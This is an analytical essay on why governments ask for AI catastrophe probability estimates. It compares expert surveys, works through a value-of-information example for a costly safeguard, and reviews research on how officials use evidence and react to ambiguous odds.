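# Why policymakers ask for AI risk estimates: better decisions, comfort, legitimacy, protection from blame, or delay

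## What officials ask for when they ask for an AI risk estimate

An AI risk estimate is a stated likelihood, or a range of likelihoods, that artificial intelligence will cause a defined harm by a given date. Researchers have made such estimates for years, mostly for each other, and governments now want them too. The US Congress has ordered assessments of catastrophic risk by statute. British officials have published scenarios for AI's near future and the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by an international panel of scientists. An official request of this kind, whether by law, contract or appointment, is a commission. Commissioned products look similar, but they answer quite different questions.

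### What a commission can buy

The simplest estimate is a single probability, usually one person's, known in public debate as P(doom), short for "probability of doom". McGreevy (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, lists two higher figures: about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with no time limit, and a reported 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, assuming nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. Averaging these figures would not make sense, because one covers ten years, one has no time limit and one assumes government inaction. Harford (2026), in *The problem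 with P(doom)*, mocks the habit of making up a number when there are too many considerations to hold in one's head, which is a fair criticism of any number given without a definition or an argument.

In an expert survey, many people answer the same question. In a much-cited example from 2023, 1,321 AI researchers gave a probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%. The median is the answer of the middle respondent; a minority with very high answers raised the mean to about three times the median. A Delphi study is a survey in several rounds, in which respondents answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial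 Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports one conducted with 272 experts from 37 countries in the autumn of 2025.

A survey can ask about AI risk without asking for a probability. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam) describes a University College London survey of over 4,000 researchers, which found that existential threat was not their main concern. That result is compatible with the 5% median, since a person can think a disaster fairly likely and still worry more about something nearer. But the two results make very different headlines, and whoever commissions a survey chooses which question to ask.

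A range should show how uncertain an estimate is, but it is easy to misread which uncertainty it covers. The Delphi panel gave one risk, AI with dangerous capabilities, a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, with a confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. That interval shows how much the panel's average might change with a different draw of similar experts. The experts' individual opinions varied much more widely. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes were, so a minister would be wrong to tell parliament that experts put the risk between 17% and 26%.

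A panel can review the evidence without estimating an overall likelihood. Its appointed members read the research and write down what it supports and where it conflicts. The International AI Safety Report is one such review, and it covers threats from algorithmic bias to catastrophic loss of control over AI systems. This kind of review gives officials arguments that others can check, but no number to compare with a risk limit.

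Scenarios are even less like forecasts. A scenario describes a possible future so that planners can test their plans against it, and it has no likelihood attached unless someone adds one. Some studies combine the two. The Delphi experts rated every risk twice, first assuming that governments and organisations add no new safeguards, then assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". Under the second assumption, the figure for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%, and the figure for reckless competition between AI developers or states fell from 16.6% to 7%. This is close to a conditional forecast, which estimates what happens if a stated policy is or is not adopted, but the study never stated the policy. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description brief and accept that different experts may have imagined different measures.

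### How far the estimates disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, runs a standing panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In May and June 2026, the Institute asked the panel how likely AI was to cause a global catastrophe. The experts estimated a 0.3% chance by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026). The Delphi experts, looking at almost the same five years as the 2030 estimate, gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe.

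| Who answered | What counts as the harm | By when | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, 2026 | AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2030; 2050; 2100 | 0.3%; 2%; 5% |
| Saeri and colleagues, 272 experts, 2025 | One AI risk causes over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation | 2030 | At least 10% for 18 of 24 risks (means) |
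| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | 5% (median); 16.2% (mean) |
| Audience at a Harvard event, in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | Nearly the same wording | No date | About 50% (median) |

The Delphi panel's highest figure, 21.5%, is about seventy times the 0.3% estimate. Much of the gap comes from different definitions of "catastrophe". The lower estimate requires the deaths of a tenth of humanity, or some 800 million people, while the Delphi study's threshold is 1 million deaths. An outcome could also count as a catastrophe in the Delphi study without any deaths, through financial loss or something like the worldwide collapse of democracy. Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after pilot tests, because some of the risks already do more than $10 billion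 of damage a year.

An estimate of AI risk can depend heavily on how much harm an event must cause to count. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 there will be an event in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, and a 2% chance that a tenth of humanity will die by the same date. The same panel gave both estimates in the same weeks, and the first is about thirty times the second. The experts also estimated that the smaller event, if it happens, has a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying 62% by one quarter gives about 15% by 2031. This is rough, since medians do not strictly multiply, but it is among the Delphi figures for single risks.

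The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of definitions. The death threshold is fifty in one study and a million in the other, though both use $100 billion for damage. The Institute also asked about any AI-driven event, while the Delphi experts rated risks one at a time. Nobody has asked both panels the same questions. Definitions probably explain most of the gap between the panels, and real disagreement probably explains some of it.

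Readers may also wrongly infer from the count of 18 risks that at least one catastrophe is very likely. If each risk had exactly a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If the catastrophes could only happen together, it would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the joint probability. They expect the outcomes to be correlated and warn against inferring a high joint probability from their results. Readers can easily miss such qualifications in news coverage. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opens with a one-in-five chance of harm that could kill millions, and mentions only further down that a financial loss would also have counted.

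The two studies' estimates also differ because of method and recruitment. The Institute reports medians and the Delphi study reports means, and the 2023 survey shows that this choice alone can triple a figure. The Delphi experts were specialists in AI risk who rated only the dangers they knew best, and some had nominated themselves. Saeri and colleagues concede that such people tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than superforecasters (forecasters with a record of accurate predictions) do. The Harvard audience is a cruder example of how results can vary with who is asked. Its median was ten times that of the AI researchers on nearly the same question, though two years of AI progress and some wording changes also separate the two groups.

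The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggests that the disagreement would remain even if everyone used one definition and talked it through. The Institute brought together 22 people, some worried about AI and some sceptical, to look for the near-term questions that would most change their minds. The worried group put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%, and discussion did not close the gap. Their estimates were much closer, at 40% and 30%, for a broader set of harms over the next thousand years, so part of the disagreement was about how soon things would go wrong and how badly.

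This disagreement is also old. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Institute ran with 169 forecasters, AI experts gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and superforecasters gave 2.13%. Hadshar's account, written with the Institute, describes four stages of deliberation, with prizes for persuasive reasoning. Since nobody could wait until 2100 to check the long-range answers, the organisers scored them by how well each forecaster predicted what the others would say. Someone who is good at that may not be good at predicting the future. The estimates predate most of today's AI systems and are now only of historical interest.

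### Odds that nobody knows

Suppose one urn holds fifty red balls and fifty black ones, so the chance of drawing red is one half. A second urn also holds a hundred red and black balls, but you don't know the mix. Asked for the chance of red, you might say one half again because you have no reason to favor either color. This time the answer reflects your ignorance of the mix rather than a known fact about the urn. The second situation, in which the probabilities themselves are unknown, is called ambiguity.

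AI catastrophe is like the second urn, whose mix is unknown. With a real urn, you could learn the mix by drawing a ball, putting it back and repeating. You can't do that with a global catastrophe, so experts have to argue about the mix from theory and from smaller accidents. Taking the median of their answers gives a single number but leaves the mix unknown. Asking new kinds of respondent doesn't settle the matter either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the 2023 question to 241 language models, and the 10% in its title is another estimate made without repeated draws.

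An unconditional estimate of AI risk depends partly on a guess about what governments will do, including the one that requested it. In the Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if AI advances slowly and 5% if it advances rapidly. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into adopting protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

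Officials keep requesting numbers on which informed people differ tenfold or a hundredfold, and which no one can check before the decision is due. Wide disagreement may be exactly when a government should seek advice, but that doesn't explain how officials would use the number. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. Yet when Hadshar and the Institute compared how the two groups would spend an extra $10,000 on reducing existential risks, both gave AI the largest share.

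Officials could have five motives for asking for an AI risk estimate. They may want to make a better decision, in which case the estimate has decision value, the expected gain from possibly making a better choice. They may want comfort, the relief of having a figure where the odds were unknown, even if it changes nothing. They may want legitimacy, which means showing others that a decision rests on proper procedure and expertise. They may want to avoid blame by reducing their share of the responsibility if something goes wrong. Or they may want to delay a decision, in which case the estimate's content hardly matters.

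Few researchers have studied the people who commission AI risk estimates, so most of the evidence on their motives comes from officials in other fields. The motives are also hard to separate because one request can serve several, and the people involved may have none in common. Legislators may order a report because voting for more study is easier than voting on a ban. The agency that runs it may mainly want a procedure that no auditor can fault, and the minister who cites it two years later may want support for a decision already made.

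## Decision value: when an estimate could change a choice, and whether officials let it

The most respectable reason to commission a risk estimate is that it might lead to a better decision, and decision theorists have a standard way to put a price on that. First work out the expected result if the government chooses now, with what it already knows. Then work out the expected result if it sees the estimate first and chooses afterwards. The second figure minus the first is the value of information. In symbols,

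V = E[ maxₐ E(U(a) | s) ] − maxₐ E(U(a))

where a is an option open to the government, U(a) is how well that option turns out, and s is the content of the estimate. In the first term the government picks the best option for each possible s, and the outer average weights the results by how likely each s is. In the second term it has to pick one option without knowing s. If the same option is best for every s, the two terms are equal and the estimate is worth nothing, however interesting it may be.

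### A worked example

Suppose a safeguard costs $2 billion and halves the chance of a $100 billion loss. If that chance is p, the safeguard prevents an average loss of p × $50 billion, so it pays for itself when p is above 2/50, or 4%. This is the action threshold, the level of risk at which the best choice changes. (The calculation counts only expected money. A government willing to pay extra to avoid a disaster would have a lower threshold, but the reasoning would be the same.)

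Officials think there is a three-in-four chance that p is 1% and a one-in-four chance that it is 9%, so the average is 3%. At 3%, the safeguard would prevent an expected loss of $1.5 billion but costs $2 billion, so the government doesn't buy it.

Now suppose a study could find the true risk. If the risk is 1%, the government still doesn't buy the safeguard, so the study changes nothing. If it is 9%, the safeguard prevents an expected loss of $4.5 billion, and buying it leaves the government $2.5 billion better off. There is a one in four chance that the risk is 9%, so the government should be willing to pay up to 0.25 × ($4.5 billion − $2 billion) = $625 million for the study.

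If the only possibilities were 1% and 3.5%, the same study would be worth nothing. Officials might be relieved to know which was right, but both are below 4%, so the government would turn the safeguard down either way. There would also be no reason to pay for the study if the 3% estimate were firm rather than uncertain, as it is in the example, even though the government would make the same decision today in both cases.

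Information is worth most when the decision is finely balanced. If officials thought the chance of the 9% risk was three in eight, the average risk would be exactly 4% and the study would be worth about $940 million. With even odds, the average would be 5%, and the government would buy the safeguard without the study. The study would then be worth $750 million, all of it from the chance that a reassuring estimate of 1% would save the government the cost of the safeguard.

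Real estimates contain errors. Suppose the analysts can only report the risk as "high" or "low", and they are right 80% of the time in either case. They will report "high" in 35% of cases: 20% where the risk is 9%, and 15% where it is 1%. After a "high" report the average risk is about 5.6%, so the government buys. It gains $2.5 billion when the risk is 9% and wastes $1.5 billion when it is 1%, which makes the study worth $275 million, less than half the value of a study with no errors.

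| How often the analysts are right | Value if the government allows for their errors | Value if it takes every report at face value |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $625 million | $625 million |
| 90% | $450 million | $450 million |
| 80% | $275 million | $275 million |
| 70% | $100 million | $100 million |
| 60% | 0 | −$75 million |
| 50% | 0 | −$250 million |

Below about 64%, a "high" report no longer raises the average risk above 4%, so a sensible government ignores it. A government that believes the report anyway does worse than it would have with no study.

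If the analysts miss a high risk, the government is no worse off than it would be without them, because it wasn't going to buy the safeguard anyway. But a false alarm costs it $1.5 billion. Analysts who caught every high risk but also raised a false alarm in five out of nine low-risk cases would therefore add no value. If the government would buy the safeguard by default, the harmful error is instead a false reassurance.

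The example also works only if the answer arrives while the choice is still open and waiting for it has no downside, which is often not the case.

### No threshold to cross

Any such calculation needs a threshold, and Britain has not set one for AI. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in the country's AI safety framework. The first is "Missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds". The committee thinks researchers can inform the decision about which risks society should accept, but the government has to make it and answer to Parliament for it.

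An estimate can be useful even without a threshold for action, since a cabinet can get the number first and argue about it afterwards. But officials who haven't defined the harm don't know which estimate to request. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put one AI harm at 62% by 2050 and a much larger one at 2%, and a ministry could reasonably have asked about either. Without a threshold, officials also can't tell how accurate the estimate has to be. And once the number is public, anyone can set the threshold just above or below it to justify the decision they already wanted.

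The threshold is also very sensitive to its inputs. It equals C/(rL), where C is the cost of the safeguard, L is the size of the loss, and r is the share of the risk that the safeguard removes. Valuing the loss at $1 trillion instead of $100 billion lowers the threshold from 4% to 0.4%. If the loss stays at $100 billion but the safeguard removes only a tenth of the risk instead of half, the threshold rises from 4% to 20%.

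A disagreement between forecasters affects a government's decision only if its threshold for adopting a safeguard lies between their estimates. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity at 12%, and superforecasters put it at 2.13%. If a government's threshold for that harm were 4%, its decision would depend on which group it believed. If the threshold were 0.4%, both estimates would justify the safeguard, and the government wouldn't need to settle the disagreement. The lower threshold is easier to defend for a harm on that scale, but a government has to state its threshold before anyone can use it.

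People also disagree about the other quantities in the formula. In *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs, Rough (2026) notes continuing disagreement over what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. A probability estimate addresses only how likely they are.

For an estimate to change a choice, the government must also have something it can do differently. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's list of gaps also includes the lack of any power to restrict or halt the deployment of an AI system, and of a legal right of access to models for testing. The AI Security Institute, the government's testing and research body, depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, and the committee points out that this doesn't guarantee action when the Institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. A high estimate could still persuade ministers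 to ask Parliament for such powers, but that is slower and less certain than using powers they already have, which lowers the estimate's value.

An exchange at the end of November 2026 shows how officials use risk advice when they have no threshold for action. The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who read two passages aloud to a committee of MPs the next day. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the Institute concluded that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. It said it was "highly uncertain" about this, and the passages give no probability. Burnham responded with four principles: human control at every level, openness by developers, independent checks on them, and using AI for good. None of these takes effect at a particular level of risk, so a probability would not have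 triggered any of them.

The letter's effect is unclear. Burnham told the MPs that his intervention had come from the Institute, talks with AI companies and conversations with other leaders. He had already promised in September to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency, so the letter can't have led to that promise. It may have affected when he spoke and how strongly.

### Are the probabilities good enough to use?

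Even with a threshold in place, the estimates might be too poor to compare with it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue this about human extinction in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They object to governments using such forecasts, but not to their use as an academic exercise or to help private companies. A state that restricts what people may do owes them a justification, they argue, so a policymaker who acts on a probability must be able to explain where it came from. They see only three ways for a forecaster to convince a sceptic, and they think all three fail for extinction caused by AI.

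A forecaster can estimate a risk by counting how often it occurred in a group of similar cases, called a reference class. Insurers do this when they price a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Forecasters have proposed several reference classes for human extinction from AI, including the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these provides any evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

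A forecaster can also use a theory to calculate the risk. This works for asteroids, although nobody has seen one cause a global catastrophe. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, they know how frequency falls as size rises, and they can use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would have to be to cause one. AI risk depends on how the technology progresses and how people govern it, and no one has a comparable model of either.

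That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They cite the spread of answers in the 2022 tournament, where a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on a chart.

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a forecaster can have a good record on other questions and still overstate rare risks. One forecaster always knows the true probability of an event. A second does too, but never gives an estimate below 1%, so she overstates any risk below that. Each answers a different set of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. It would take about a hundred million questions under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to be 95% sure that the first forecaster scores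 better, so they conclude that nobody could ever detect the exaggeration.

This argument about track records is overstated. It requires huge numbers of questions because the forecasters answer different ones, and because 99 in every 100 concern events too likely to reveal the difference between the forecasters. If both answered the same questions, all about independent events with a true chance below 1%, roughly a thousand would be enough. Fewer would reveal gross exaggeration. If a forecaster correctly gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events, she should expect about three to happen, and there is only a 5% chance that none will. But no one has even 300 questions that resemble AI extinction closely enough for success on them to count. The argument about track records therefore reduces to the argument about reference classes, which is strong.

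Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. One popular scoring rule also pushes estimates up, because it gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero to something that then happens but no similar penalty for assigning 1% to something that never does. In the safeguard example, this would mean that analysts raise many false alarms and officials take them at face value, which makes a study worse than useless. For extinction, an error of one percentage point could have enormous consequences, because even a 1% chance of losing billions of lives can seem to justify stopping AI development.

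Officials may also not grasp how large a given probability is. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. They would call someone an optimist only if the figure were about a thousand times lower.

One reply from defenders of forecasting is that words are worse than numbers for describing risk. People attach very different odds to "unlikely" or "a serious possibility", so two officials can agree on a phrase while disagreeing a hundredfold about the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor's own essay refers to policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible", which is also a vague statement about probability.

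A more important reply is that a government can't avoid judging the risk. If it declines the $2 billion safeguard, it has acted as though the risk were below 4%, whether or not anyone wrote that down. A reader commenting on the essay made a similar point, that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can confidently say that restricting AI development would be unnecessary or would even raise the risk. They answer this kind of objection by placing the burden of proof on those who want to restrict people's freedom. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether leaving AI alone is a neutral starting point or a choice that needs justifying like any other, which better forecasts can't settle.

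Forecasts can also help officials identify early signs to watch for, even when no one can check the final number. In the safeguard example, the 1% and 9% estimates might come from two rival views of AI. On the worried view, there is an 80% chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack shuts down a national power grid within the next few years, compared with 10% on the sceptical view. Officials again give the worried view a one-in-four chance of being right. If the attack happens, that chance rises to 73%, the average risk rises to 6.8%, and the safeguard becomes worth buying. If it doesn't happen, the average risk falls to about 1.5%. Watching for the attack is worth nearly $390 million, more than the study with 80% accuracy, although it never settles which view is right.

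This works only if the two sides disagree about something that will happen soon, and if it happens early enough for the safeguard to help. The first condition is hard to meet. The Forecasting Research Institute's worried and sceptical participants looked for such questions and still disagreed widely about AI risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept some of this. They favour forecasts of AI milestones, such as test results or effects on the economy, because forecasters can build a relevant track record on them. But they warn about how milestones are defined. On the forecasting website Metaculus, more than 1,300 people gave a combined 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. The question defined intelligence by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it told policymakers very little.

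They also want governments to choose policies that make sense across the range of risk estimates. If the safeguard cost $20 million instead of $2 billion, the threshold for buying it would be 0.04%, and both the sceptic who estimates the risk at 1% and the worrier who estimates it at 9% would buy it. No estimate in that range would change the decision, so none would have decision value. Disagreement about the probabilities matters for expensive policies, such as limits on AI development or on the release of models that anyone can download.

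Another reader pointed out that a government needs to know how much a policy would reduce the risk (the r in the threshold formula), which even an accurate probability of doom doesn't provide. For an asteroid, one can estimate the risk if nobody acts, and then how much a deflection mission would reduce it. AI has no obvious baseline of this kind, because companies work on making their systems controllable as an ordinary part of building a product. The reader concluded that the probabilistic approach was useless. A more modest conclusion is that officials should ask for conditional forecasts that each specify a policy.

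Narayanan and Kapoor argue persuasively that estimates of extinction risk are unreliable. A single headline probability is a poor basis for an expensive decision. Their argument is weaker against forecasts of nearer events, and it gives no reason to think that a government can decide well without stating the odds.

### Whether officials act on what they learn

The government in the example learns that the risk is 9% and buys the safeguard. But real officials may not want the information, may not believe it, or may believe it and do nothing. Researchers have tested all three possibilities, mostly with officials dealing with schools, taxes and unpaid bills.

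Officials do seem to want evidence. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) offered research findings to 764 Brazilian municipal officials, about half of them mayors. Each official first guessed how much an early-childhood programme would raise children's test scores in their own town. The researchers then described a real trial of such a programme, giving only its location and the number of children in it. Each official had 100 tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States and could give up some of them to learn the trial's result. Officials stated the most tickets they would give up, and a random draw set the number required. Because a low bid couldn't reduce that number, they had no reason to understate what the result was worth to them.

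Almost all the officials (99%) bid something, and the average bid was about 45 tickets, which the researchers valued at roughly $36. They offered about 9% more for trials with large samples. Officials whose towns had already run such a programme bid more than others, as one would expect if they wanted the answer for a decision. But the tickets were a windfall from the experiment, so a mayor's willingness to spend them shows little about what the town would pay from its budget.

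The officials also changed their minds, though unevenly. On average, they gave about two-thirds of the weight to their old estimate and one-third to the trial's result. But 28% ignored the result completely, another 15% moved in the wrong direction, and 13% overshot it. Some of this is rounding, since officials could answer only in steps of a tenth of a standard deviation, but many who had bid for a finding still ignored it. Hjort and colleagues observe that someone who buys a finding only to persuade others might well not update their own estimate, so willingness to pay doesn't prove that the buyer has a decision to make.

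Vivalt and Coville found a similar pattern among staff of international development banks and others at their workshops. According to Hjort and colleagues, the typical participant gave a hypothetical study about half the weight, and a substantial share didn't update at all. Vivalt and Coville's participants also responded more to good news than to bad and paid too little attention to how precise a study was. The Brazilian officials also paid too little attention to precision, but they didn't respond more to good news.

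It would be risky to expect the same from officials who read AI risk estimates. The Brazilians were looking at trials that had measured an effect on children, so a larger sample did mean a more reliable answer. Trusting larger samples would mislead them about AI, because even a survey of 1,321 researchers contains no observations of AI catastrophes. If development staff lean towards good news even about school meals, officials might also discount warnings about a technology they hope will bring growth, though no one has tested this directly.

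Politicians with strong views are harder to persuade with evidence. Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, ran randomised survey experiments in which 954 Danish politicians interpreted information that either fitted or contradicted their existing attitudes. The politicians tended to misread evidence that contradicted their views. Giving them more evidence made their prior attitudes matter more, contrary to what the researchers had expected. This finding probably applies to AI better than the Brazilian result does, because AI estimates leave much more room for interpretation. A politician who dislikes one expert panel's figure can easily find another panel with a different one. If the Danish pattern holds, a government that commissions a second and third estimate to persuade its doubters may strengthen their doubts instead.

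Whether an estimate is expressed in numbers or words can also affect decisions. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested a common worry among intelligence analysts that exact numbers make decision-makers overconfident. They gave national security professionals hypothetical decisions, with the chances expressed in numbers for some and in words for others. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support risky action and more willing to gather further information. But when the professionals had to make the estimates themselves, using numbers did worsen overconfidence, especially among the least accurate.

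This experiment is the closest of these to AI risk because it concerns serious decisions about single events. It suggests that a minister who hears "3%" may be more careful than one who hears "unlikely". But it is unclear what being careful would mean in AI policy, since some people think restricting AI is the risky action and others think allowing it is. Wanting more information can also become a reason never to decide. And the experiment can't show how people respond to very small probabilities when experts' estimates differ by a factor of a hundred.

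Officials who believe a finding may still not act on it. In a second experiment, Hjort and colleagues invited a random half of 1,818 Brazilian mayors at a national convention to a 45-minute session about research on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. Of those invited, 38% came. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked town officials whether their town was sending such letters. Attending the session had raised the chance by 10 percentage points, from a base of 32%. Attendance didn't lead towns to adopt another common tax policy, so the mayors hadn't simply become keener on collecting taxes.

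This is good evidence that information can change what a government does, but the conditions were very favourable. A reminder letter is cheap, a mayor can order one without anyone's approval, it has worked in several trials, and it brings in money soon afterwards. A costly AI safeguard has none of these advantages. Hjort and colleagues leave open whether a lack of information is what holds back more difficult and expensive policies.

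The evidence is less encouraging for governments that had helped to produce the research themselves. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, which helps governments test small changes to letters and emails. City staff had helped to design the trials, and the changes cost little. On average, they raised the share of people who did what the city wanted, such as paying a bill, from 15% to about 17%. Starting in 2021, the researchers asked every department whether it was using the version it had tested.

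Cities adopted the changes they had tested in 27% of cases. The trial results made surprisingly little difference. Cities adopted 30% of the changes that had clearly worked, 25% of those with a positive but uncertain result, and 25% of those that had apparently done harm. They adopted changes with larger effects somewhat more often, at 38% in the top third against 17% in the bottom third, though in a sample this small that gap could be chance. DellaVigna and colleagues calculate that the cities got about a third of the improvement available to them.

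Suppose the government in the safeguard example has a similar record: it buys the safeguard 25% of the time when it has no clear evidence and 30% of the time when it knows the risk is high. A perfect study would then raise the chance of buying by only five percentage points in the one case in four where buying is right. Its value would be 0.25 × 0.05 × $2.5 billion, or about $31 million, instead of $625 million. City letters are very different from AI policy, and officials might take evidence about a possible catastrophe more seriously than evidence about a bill reminder. But the calculation shows how much less an estimate is worth when the people who receive it rarely act on it.

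Whether a city kept a tested letter depended most on whether it had already been sending one. Cities kept the new version in 14 of 21 cases where the trial had changed an existing letter, and in 6 of 52 where the letter was new. Academics and members of nudge units had expected a gap of 11 percentage points, but it was 55. DellaVigna and colleagues attributed the gap to inertia. An existing letter already has staff and a routine behind it, so changing the wording is easy, while somebody has to set these up again for a new one after the trial ends. When they asked city employees what would most help them adopt successful changes, having leaders make it a priority came near the top and stronger evidence near the bottom.

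For AI, this suggests that an estimate will have more effect if it informs a decision officials already make regularly, such as whether to approve a government purchase or how much to spend on a testing programme. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that Britain has no legislative framework for the most advanced AI systems, so officials make few such decisions about them. Ministers who received a high estimate would first have to create a procedure for acting on it.

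## Ambiguity aversion: the wish to be rid of unknown odds

The officials in the safeguard example knew there was a one-in-four chance that the risk was 9%. Real officials may have no idea what that chance is. Many people dislike this and prefer known probabilities to unknown ones when the prizes are the same, which economists call ambiguity aversion. Officials who share this preference might want an AI risk estimate even when it is unlikely to change their decision.

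In the two-urn example, the first urn holds fifty red and fifty black balls, and the second holds an unknown mix. You pick a colour, then an urn, and win a prize if you draw your colour. Most people choose the first urn, although no opinion about the second urn justifies this. If you suspect the second holds fewer red balls than black, betting on black there gives you better odds. If you have no suspicion either way, the urns are equally good. Daniel Ellsberg described the puzzle in 1961, and economists still argue about whether the preference is a mistake.

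### The urns at the Paris climate conference

Most experiments on ambiguity aversion use students, but Berger and Bosetti's *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?* reports one with people who work on policy. In December 2015 they interviewed 80 participants from 49 countries at COP21, the United Nations climate conference in Paris. Forty-three were negotiators, including three heads of delegation. Most of the others came from campaign groups and universities, so "policymakers" is a loose description of the whole sample.

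Each participant compared the fifty-fifty urn with three others, one at a time, and could also say they had no preference. For one urn, a coin toss decided whether all the balls were red or all were black. For another, one expert with an excellent record said that every ball was red, and a second, with an equally excellent record, said that every ball was black. The last was Ellsberg's urn, with a hundred balls in an unknown mix. A correct bet won €50, but the researchers paid only one respondent in 50, so a bet was worth about 50 cents on average. They later repeated the test with 189 university students, who played one of their choices for a €15 prize.

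| Urn compared with the fifty-fifty urn | Policymakers who preferred fifty-fifty | Policymakers who didn't mind | Students who preferred fifty-fifty | Students who didn't mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 30% | 51% | 17% | 71% |
| Two experts who disagree | 51% | 29% | 62% | 31% |
| Unknown mix | 57.5% | 27.5% | 70% | 21% |

A majority of the policymakers were ambiguity averse, though fewer than among the students. Another 15% preferred the unknown mix.

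The coin-toss urn helps test whether people avoid unknown odds only because they get the arithmetic wrong. It involves compound risk, a chance that depends on another chance, but the overall probability of winning is still one half. Someone who can't see this might avoid the unknown mix for the same reason. Berger and Bosetti therefore divided the participants by quantitative skill, which they judged by how closely each had followed a set of climate forecasts earlier in the interview, though this may measure attention as much as skill. In the more skilled group, 67% treated the coin-toss urn as equal to the fifty-fifty one, against 35% in the less skilled group. Skill made no clear difference to attitudes to the unknown mix. 79% of the more skilled group and 68% of the less skilled group had a preference for or against it, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

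With about forty people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. But Aydogan, Berger and Bosetti ran two further experiments and also found ambiguity aversion at every level of sophistication. Complexity explained part of this aversion, but only among less sophisticated participants. So teaching ministers about probability would probably not stop them from disliking unknown odds.

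The urn with the two experts most resembles AI risk, where officials hear from well-qualified people who flatly disagree. About half the policymakers avoided it, and 34 of those 41 also avoided the urn with the unknown mix. Conflicting advice seems to bother people in much the same way as having no advice. Officials who ask a second panel for an estimate and get a very different answer may therefore feel no better than before.

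Urn experiments still differ greatly from AI policy. Chen and Schonger (2022), in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?*, point out that in a typical experiment someone else knows the "unknown" odds, so participants may just be wary of betting against a better-informed person. That suspicion is less relevant to an AI catastrophe, because nobody knows the odds, but it still has some relevance because AI companies know more about their own systems than ministers do.

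### What negotiators did with forecasts

If officials wanted above all to escape unknown odds, we might expect them to readily adopt a good forecast. In *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues gave forecasts to 217 people at the same conference, more than half of them negotiators. Each participant first gave a probability for each of four ranges of global warming by 2100: below 2°C, 2–3°C, 3–4°C and above 4°C. Only 18% gave figures that added up to 100%, so the researchers rescaled the others' answers for the analysis. After this first round, the researchers described a path for future emissions, showed participants what 30 climate models predicted for it, and asked for the probabilities again.

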